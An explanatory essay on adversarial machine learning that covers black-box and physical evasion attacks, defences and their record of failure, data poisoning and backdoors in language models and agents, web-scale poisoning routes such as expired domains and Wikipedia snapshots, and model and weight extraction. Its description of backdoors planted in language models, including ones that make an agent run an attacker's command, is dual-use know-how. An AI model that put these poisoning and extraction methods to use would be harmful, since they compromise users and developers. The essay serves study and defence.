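An attacker who can only query the model can't compute its gradient, but can often find a substitute. In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each answer. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that changes the input slightly in a random direction, for example by making one pixel brighter or darker. The attack keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct answer falls, then tries another direction. The program takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

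Other score-based attacks estimate the gradient by nudging the input and comparing the scores before and after. Nudging each of 10,000 features separately would take at least 10,000 queries per step. Attackers can use fewer queries by nudging many features at once in random directions and averaging the resulting estimates.

A decision-based attack needs only the model's final label. The Boundary Attack, an early method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, starts from an image that the model labels the way the attacker wants. It then moves in small random steps towards the image the attacker wants to disguise, discarding any step that brings back the correct label. Later methods find better directions along the boundary, so they need fewer queries.

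Real services put further limits on attackers. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed attacks for cases where the attacker can make only a few queries, sees only part of the model's output, or sees only labels. They fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, into giving an answer they chose.

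Transfer attacks can avoid most of the queries, since the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate model. Many models learn similar boundaries between classes, so an image that fools one often fools another. Vassilev and colleagues report that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Using several surrogates together helps, because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on features specific to one.

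Attackers can also combine the two approaches. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) used a group of surrogates to guide queries to the target. This attack needed up to a thousand times fewer queries than methods that estimated the gradient from the target's scores alone, and it fooled Google Cloud Vision with about 400 queries. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reported success rates above 90% against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. All of these results describe the services as they were several years ago.

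Transfer matters most for attacks in the physical world. Someone who sticks a pattern on a wall doesn't see the scores that a passing machine computes, so they can't use those scores to improve the pattern. They have to refine it beforehand, on a surrogate model or another copy of the product.

### From an image file to a printed pattern

A perturbation that works in an image file may stop working once the image is printed and photographed. The printer alters the colours, and the photograph also depends on the camera's distance and angle, the lighting, and any blur. These changes can easily erase a perturbation that relies on exact pixel values.

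Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the change for many conditions together:

*maximise the average of L(w, t(x + δ), y) over transformations t*

Each *t* simulates a viewing condition by shrinking, rotating, darkening or blurring the pattern, or by combining these changes. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, applies them to the current pattern, and changes the pattern in the direction that increases the average loss. A pattern that works only from straight ahead at noon has a low average loss, so the search moves towards patterns that work under most of the conditions.

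The attacker has to guess the conditions well, because a pattern prepared for daylight may fail under street lamps. Making a pattern work across different conditions also tends to require a larger change, which is one reason physical attacks look like stickers and patches instead of faint noise. In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small area of the scene as much as necessary, with no limit on how much each pixel in it can change.

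Face recognition was among the first targets. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed glasses frames that could let a wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. They consider object detectors harder to fool than classifiers, because a detector examines many overlapping regions at different scales and an adversarial pattern has to work in all of them.

For audio, they cite an attack that slightly alters a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses. For the attack to work through a microphone, the attacker would also have to allow for the loudspeaker, the room and background noise, much as the maker of a printed pattern allows for changes in light.

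### Defences and what they cost

If developers could fix the weakness, easy access to the input would matter much less. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) groups most defences into training the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, trying to detect and reject them, and cleaning the input first.

Adversarial training belongs to the first group, and Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few approaches that have held up. The developer attacks the model during training, attaches the correct labels to the resulting images, and trains on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations:

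*minimise over w the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]*

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above, which the developer solves approximately with projected gradient descent. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. Old adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so the developer has to keep generating new ones. A ten-step attack therefore adds ten gradient computations each time a training image is used.

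In 2017 the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way got 46% of images right under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard test with small photographs in ten classes. They wrote that this result, and better ones on handwritten digits, suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach".

Progress since then has been slow. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with a fixed group of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 models with undefended ones. The following table shows the most robust model in each of the four tests and how far its accuracy on ordinary images falls below that of the best undefended model.

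| Test | Limit on the change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Shortfall on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 points |

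On ImageNet, the attacks turn correct answers into wrong ones on about 17 of every 100 images, even though they can change each pixel value by at most four brightness steps. Salvatore and colleagues note that these figures are upper limits on the true robustness, because a stronger attack may find errors that the current ones miss. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Defended models often use older designs, which explains part of the shortfall. When Bunzel compared them with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the test. That gap is still serious, because a sign recogniser that resists attack but makes more mistakes in normal use could cause more accidents than it prevents if attacks are rare. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also lists slower responses among the drawbacks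 of hardening a vehicle's vision system.

Randomised smoothing offers something that adversarial training lacks, a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the leading answer has a probability *p* above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

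*σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

can alter the result, where *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

This is a small distance. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every value there by half the full range, because that change has a length of about 43. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test images, and that running a model on many noisy copies takes time.

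Formal verification uses logical or mathematical analysis to check that no allowed change to an input can alter a model's answer. Researchers have extended it from small networks to larger ones, but Vassilev and colleagues write that it still scales poorly, requires a lot of computation, and can handle only a limited range of operations.

### The record of broken defences

Many other defences seemed effective when published but soon failed. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is rarely enough for a publication any more, so researchers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at a time.

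Often the original tests were too weak. Some defences had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defender might compress each image as a JPEG file before the model processes it. Compression rounds numbers off, and rounding has no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the compression can use it when computing the model's output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise, much as expectation over transformation averages over views.

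Attacks that take account of a particular defence in this way are called adaptive, and they still work on recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning images of web-shop pages for AI agents that read them. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. A shop that wanted to mislead agents would have good reason to find out which defence they used.

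Attempts to detect adversarial examples have been no more successful. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers bypassed ten detection methods, and that later work found detection to be as hard as classifying the examples correctly.

Some of this testing can now be automated. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for a set of defences and asked them to write an attack on each one. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of agents built on 2025 models broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. The researchers caution that breaking their copy of a defence does not definitively show that the original is broken, since they may have run some with poor settings.

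They also found that old defences are hard to check. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, they managed to run the defences from only 46. They could not run the others, mostly because the software had aged or the instructions were incomplete. A developer who wanted to adopt a published defence could face the same difficulty.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that even robustness to small changes in images, which they call a "toy" problem, remains "largely unsolved". This supports the claim that there is no full repair. It doesn't show that evasion is worse than poisoning, because they also describe defences against poisoning and backdoors as hard to build and test.

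### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that few real attackers are limited to small changes. Biggio and Roli had already called the focus on minimal changes a misconception. If the objection is right, much of the mathematics above and every figure in the RobustBench table apply to a kind of attacker that is rare in practice.

The known cases support the objection. The attackers in the phishing study cropped, masked or blurred parts of their pages and did not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs and videos of others. US prosecutors say a man later used wigs to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Biggio and Roli describe similar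 behaviour by spammers, who began hiding their text inside images in 2005 and added noise to the images once filters could read them.

Yet all of these are evasion attacks. They show people using evasion for money with ordinary tools, which strengthens the case for taking it seriously, even though the attacks weaken the case for studying tiny perturbations. In most of them, the attacker wanted to deceive a security check, so they are better evidence about fraud than about physical injury.

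Researchers had a practical reason to choose small changes. Everyone agrees that a small enough change leaves the correct answer the same, so a computer can score the attack without asking a person. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to such changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that fails when an attacker alters each pixel slightly is hardly secure against an attacker who may do anything, and a model that withstands slight alterations may still fail on larger changes, such as a person putting on a wig.

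Giving up 12 points of ordinary accuracy for a good RobustBench score therefore makes sense only if the resistance to small perturbations that it measures carries over to the attacks the product will meet. The developer has to test that separately. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy as the attack grows stronger, because the model that is most accurate without an attack may be the first to fail under one.

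### Do attacks work through paid interfaces?

In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) attacked commercial cloud services instead of models on their own computers, and found black-box attacks less effective than research papers had suggested. They note that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and attribute the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency.

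Developers should therefore have less confidence in published query counts, including those that Vassilev and colleagues report. The earlier successes against Google, Amazon and Microsoft still count, because those researchers also attacked the real services. But those attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and the companies may have changed their models and safeguards many times since. Mistakes can also lead papers to underestimate attacks. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that work under tighter restrictions, which can make the older attacks look weaker than they would be with the same knowledge.

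The objection is weaker for a camera or microphone. A cloud company can charge for queries, limit them and look for suspicious activity, but nobody tracks how often a person holds a printed pattern up to a device they own. An attacker could buy the same product as the intended victim and practise on it in private. The remaining difficulty is that the pattern may fail on the victim's device, where conditions differ and the attacker may have only one attempt.

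## Why poisoning may deserve equal attention

An attacker who poisons a road-sign recogniser has to succeed only once, because the manufacturer copies the same weights into every car it sells, whereas a sticker on a sign has to fool each passing car separately, whatever the light and the angle. The flaw remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. Other developers may also build on the model and inherit the flaw, as happened with the Swedish version of the *BadNets* sign recogniser in 2017.

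Researchers have since found that backdoored language models pass ordinary tests, much as the *BadNets* model did. A developer can therefore follow normal practice and still distribute the backdoor to every user.

Experiments since 2023 have weakened the usual objection that attackers rarely control enough training data to poison a model, at least for models that learn from the public web. However, most of these experiments planted simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's largest.

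### Choosing data to suit the attacker

A poisoner has to choose training data for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the attacker's optimisation problem has the developer's problem inside it:

*maximise A(w\*) over P, where w\* minimises the total of L(w, x, y) over D ∪ P*

*D* is the clean training data, *P* is the set of poisoned examples, and *w\** is the set of weights that training on both produces. *A* measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The inner problem is ordinary training, which the developer carries out without knowing that the data includes *P*.

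To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the model for every candidate *P*. It is cheaper to practise on a small surrogate model, or to estimate how a little poison would move the weights. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive such an estimate for smooth training problems:

*w\* − w₀ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g*

The weights from clean training are *w₀*, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the data. *g* is the difference between the gradients of the loss on poisoned and on clean data, and *H* describes how sharply the loss curves around *w₀*. The same poison moves the weights further where the loss curves less sharply.

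Clean training has already brought the loss to a minimum, so a small move away from that minimum does little damage. In this smooth theory, the damage to ordinary performance grows with *ε²*, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the harm. Language models fit the theory less neatly. When Halder and colleagues trained some on corrupted text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of *ε* that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible. They measured the general quality of the model's predictions, which an availability attacker wants to ruin but a backdoor attacker tries to preserve.

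### A worked example

Suppose a detector scores every file, and malicious files tend to score higher. In its training set, the 100 harmless files average 0 and the malicious files average 10. The detector sets its threshold midway between these averages, at 5, and blocks any file that scores above it.

An attacker now gets ten extra files, each with a score of 33, into the harmless group. The average of that group becomes

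*(100 × 0 + 10 × 33) / 110 = 3*

and the threshold moves to *(3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5*. A malicious file with a score of 6, which the detector used to block, now passes. If the malicious files in the developer's test set all score above 8, the test results will look as good as before.

More generally, *k* poisoned files with a score of *v*, added to *n* harmless files that average 0, raise the threshold by *kv / 2(n + k)*. With 1,000 harmless files instead of 100, the same ten poisoned files would raise it to about 5.16, and the attacker would need 100 of them to reach 6.5. For a given *v*, this detector's threshold depends on the poisoned share of the data, which is why people long assumed that large training sets offered some protection.

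The scores of 33 are also conspicuous. A developer who discarded every supposedly harmless file with a score above 9 would remove all ten. But the attacker could still move the threshold to 6.5 by adding 50 files with a score of exactly 9, so the attack would take five times as many files but would still work.

### Availability, targeted, clean-label and backdoor poisoning

Poisoning attackers want different things from the finished model, so the definition of *A* depends on the attack. In availability poisoning, *A* is the model's loss on ordinary inputs. Flipping labels at random can be enough to raise this loss, but the developer will probably notice the drop in accuracy. Some people attempt this as a protest. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes artists who use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures, making it harder for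 AI systems to learn from them.

In targeted poisoning, *A* is high when the model gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen input, such as one person's face or one piece of malware. The model can still answer everything else correctly, so its average accuracy barely changes. But the attacker has to overcome any clean training examples that resemble the target and are correctly labeled.

Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can't choose the labels or who expects a person to check them. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attacker takes a correctly labelled photograph of a speed-limit sign and alters it slightly so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the stop sign. Training on the altered photograph teaches the model to classify anything with a similar representation as a speed-limit sign, including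 that stop sign. A person who inspects the photograph still sees a speed-limit sign with the right label.

A backdoor attacker adds examples that contain a trigger, *t*, and carry the attacker's preferred answer, *y\**. Training then minimises

*[total of L(w, x, y) over clean examples] + [total of L(w, x + t, y\*) over poisoned examples]*

Ordinary photographs of stop signs don't have a yellow square on them, so reducing one part of this sum hardly increases the other. The model can learn the right answer for plain signs and the wrong one for signs with the square. This explains why backdoored models do so well in tests, whether they process text or control vehicles and robots.

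Triggers have become more varied since *BadNets*. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists faint patterns in images as well as particular words, sentences and writing styles. A reviewer who checks a text dataset for odd symbols won't find a trigger that is a writing style.

### Getting into the data

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes from a list that is years old. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can decide what later users download from it.

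Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted the visitors. Over six months they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test whether so little poisoned data would affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a second experiment, they made a filter for explicit content reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time. They couldn't change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack.

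Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the training data even if an editor removes it minutes later. Without making any test edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, though bans and editing limits would probably keep the real figure lower.

They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data and found none. More recent reports describe attempts to influence models but not successful poisoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network has tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda, and popular chatbots do cite its sites. But a chatbot with web search could have found those sites while answering, which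 would leave its weights unchanged.

An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers checked this with 1,025 false statements, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. Anyone who uploaded such a model to a public library would pass the errors on to everyone who downloaded it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that companies may deploy a downloaded model without inspecting its behaviour, even when it can operate other software.

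### Do attackers control enough data?

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' point that training data is hard to reach used to seem even stronger for large language models, because they train on so much data. Earlier experiments had often poisoned 0.1% of the training text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

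Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to teach a language model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training text, which contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

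This is very different from the file detector, where an attacker needed ten times as many poisoned examples when there were ten times as many clean ones. A possible reason, based on the backdoor formula, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

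Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers turn a model into an assistant using a smaller set of selected examples. Here the attack planted a dangerous behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But an outsider can't reach fine-tuning data by posting on the web. They suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write it, and say that researchers have studied this possibility less.

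The fixed count is therefore good evidence against the claim that large web datasets dilute poison until it is harmless. It is less relevant to a car manufacturer that trains on video from its own test fleet, because even 250 examples are hard to insert into data that only employees and suppliers can access.

The result also covers a narrow range of behaviours. The gibberish would annoy a user but probably not injure anyone, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive realistic safety training later. When they continued to train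 one backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Later work only partly supports the fixed count. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples meant to make a model leak its fine-tuning data stayed about as effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of an attack that changes a model's attitude towards a person or subject depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. An attacker who wants to change a model's opinions may have to outweigh everything else in its training data on the subject, much as the poisoned files in the detector have to outweigh the clean ones.

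### Planting harmful behaviour

A poisoned language model could hurt people by giving them bad medical advice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

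This attack needs no trigger, so a doctor or patient could receive the false advice without the attacker doing anything more. The increase was modest, though, and the researchers counted harmful text without measuring whether patients were harmed. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone whose team did the research, attributes the vulnerability to the models' heavy reliance on unverified training data.

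A false claim on a website also has to get through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would reach a training set. They worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages in their sample. Software for extracting text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters:

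*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013*

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they used one publicly available set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some websites may also block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

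The poisoning had much less effect after fine-tuning than before it. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After both models were fine-tuned on the same clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from large models than from small ones.

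Backdoors that lead to a specific action may be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of three models and then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. All later training used clean data. When the trigger appeared, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in up to 92.7% of test cases. Without a trigger it almost never did, and its general test scores matched those of an unpoisoned model.

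Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task, and the 92.7% is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt ran the command. An agent that ran the command in 1% of independent attempts would still score about 28% on this measure. The 92.7% also applies to a trigger that can occur naturally in the victim's work. With an unusual trigger that the attacker had to insert, the score was 10.5%.

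The experiment also used a large amount of poison, around 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the text. A single run with 2,500 documents and the unusual trigger scored 1.4%. The experiment showed that a dangerous backdoor can survive the whole training process, but it didn't reliably produce such a backdoor with anywhere near 250 documents.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, with scores for the natural trigger rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as size increased. This seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning worked better on larger models. The results may differ because the teams planted different things. Ordinary fine-tuning includes many examples of even-handed answers, but it may never include the situation that triggers a backdoor. No model in either study had more than 4 billion parameters, so neither trend may hold for the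 largest models.

### Protecting the data

To protect against expired domains, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash with each web address. The hash is a short code computed from the original image, and it changes if the image changes. The downloading software recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the image but can't alter the published list. Six of the datasets the researchers studied now include hashes.

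The drawback is that harmless changes also alter the code. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their codes. A developer who kept only the matching images would lose the other 1.8 million, many of which a website had just resized or compressed.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each snapshot by a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

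Developers who download a finished model can check its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. A valid signature confirms who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the model was free of poisoning when it was signed, because the supplier may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

Filtering, which tries to remove the poison itself, works best on text that looks wrong. Graf and colleagues found that using another model to rewrite web text before training removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. They recommend treating comments separately from the main text of a page, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. The most effective version of Hu and colleagues' poison would also be hard to filter, because it was ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues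 tested 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack, even those that relied on full knowledge of it.

A developer can also change the training method so that a few examples have less influence. If the file detector used the median score of the harmless files instead of the average, ten files scoring 33 would hardly move the threshold. But this kind of protection limits the influence of unusual examples, which are often ones that a model needs to learn from. A sign recogniser that disregarded unusual photographs might disregard the few that show a stop sign in snow.

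### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

For an image classifier, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger. The defender takes each possible answer in turn and looks for the smallest pattern that produces it on almost any image:

*minimise the size of t such that f(x + t) = y\* for most images x*

Making a model classify most road signs as "speed limit" should normally require adding a large pattern to the images. If a small square is enough for one label but no others, the model probably has a backdoor. The method is less useful against large triggers, such as a colour change across the whole image.

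Language models make the search much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of just five tokens, and the defender may not know what behaviour to look for. Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence, including differences from a reference copy of the weights, a search for triggers, and the model's internal activity. In a trial on 22 models, it correctly labelled four of the five backdoored ones, but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

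A company could use such a scanner to decide which suspect models to investigate first, but not to approve models for use, and Tanveer recommends the same. Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a finished model could reveal a planted attitude, but this worked much less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

Checking a model's output avoids the need to find the trigger. Alber and colleagues compared a medical model's answers with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. According to the review of clinical uses, this method caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The method requires a trustworthy database for the subject. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, since the agent has to issue the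 harmful command whatever the trigger was.

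## Why extraction may matter more than it seems

An attacker can copy a road-sign recogniser by querying it, without changing how it works. Cars that use the model still stop at stop signs, and at first the owner loses only the model's secrecy. Extracting the training data instead invades someone's privacy, but it doesn't cause wrong outputs either. Fernández Llorca and colleagues would make audits for model extraction optional for similar reasons.

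Extraction may deserve a higher rank than last because of the harm that can follow it. An attacker who has copied a model can probe the copy offline for as long as necessary to prepare an evasion attack on the original. A copied language model may have the original's skills without the safeguards that keep people from misusing them. And a medical record extracted from a model can harm the patient without any further attack.

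### Solving for the weights

The simplest extraction attack needs little more than school algebra. A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds an offset, *b*, and turns the total, *z*, into a confidence between 0 and 1:

*f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b*

Anyone who sees the confidence can reverse the last step. The log-odds, *ln(f / (1 − f))*, equal *z*, so every answer gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights.

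Suppose a fraud detector uses two features and blocks any payment with a confidence above 0.5. Its secret weights are 2 and −1, and its offset is 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Confidence | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w₁* = 2 and *w₂* = −1. The recovery is exact if the service returns unrounded confidences, and correct to two decimal places if it rounds them as in the table.

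The attacker can also use the weights to get past the detector. A payment at (1, 0) has a score, *z*, of 2.5, so the detector blocks it. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, (−2, 1). Half a step in that direction leads to (0, 0.5), where the score is zero, and anything slightly further gets through. The attacker can work this out on paper, so the detector's owner sees only three unremarkable queries.

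In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on models they had trained themselves, including some on Amazon's cloud service. A logistic model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to extract it. Extracting their two-class models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and they estimated that an attack on Google's service would cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much training data the owner collected.

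Tramèr and colleagues also targeted the BigML credit-risk model. It was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so its confidences don't vary smoothly and the equations don't work. The researchers instead used each confidence value to identify the path an input had taken through the tree, then varied one feature at a time to find where the path changed.

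For small neural networks, the researchers trained a copy to reproduce the original's confidence scores. With 11,125 queries, the copy of a network with 2,225 parameters agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of the inputs tested. NIST's statement that exact extraction is impossible therefore can't apply to the simplest models. However, none of these methods comes close to copying a network with billions of weights.

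### Accuracy, fidelity and the weights file

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a copy can be good, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does a particular job as well as the original. A copy with high fidelity gives the same output as the original on every input, including the ones the original gets wrong. Two sign recognisers that are each right on 95% of signs could disagree on 10% of them, if they make their mistakes on different signs.

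A rival who wants a cheap product only needs the copied model to be accurate. Someone preparing an evasion attack is better off with fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the original's outputs even when they are wrong, because the attacker wants to find the original's mistakes. Fidelity isn't essential, though, since transfer attacks often work from a rough surrogate.

A thief who breaks into the company's servers and takes the weights file gets a copy with perfect fidelity without sending a query. This isn't extraction as defined here, because it doesn't use the model's outputs, and limits on queries don't prevent it. The company has to protect the file as it would any other secret, with access controls, encryption and checks on staff. The stolen model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but the thief can remove them with more training.

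News reports about "stolen" models often blur this difference. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its answers through fake accounts. As Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* points out, Alibaba did not obtain Claude's weights, source code or training data.

Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a language model's actual weights through a public interface. The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be a few thousand internal numbers and 100,000 tokens. Each list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* fixed lists, so if *h* were 2, two lists of scores would normally be enough to build every later one. The researchers collected lists until they could build new ones from those they already had, and the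 number they needed was *h*. The same lists also gave them the weights of the last layer, apart from a change of coordinates that they couldn't determine.

OpenAI's interface reported log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the boost. Recovering one full list of scores this way takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

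With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, they found only *h*, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. But they had found a way to read secret weights through two features that customers used for ordinary work and that neither company had treated as a risk.

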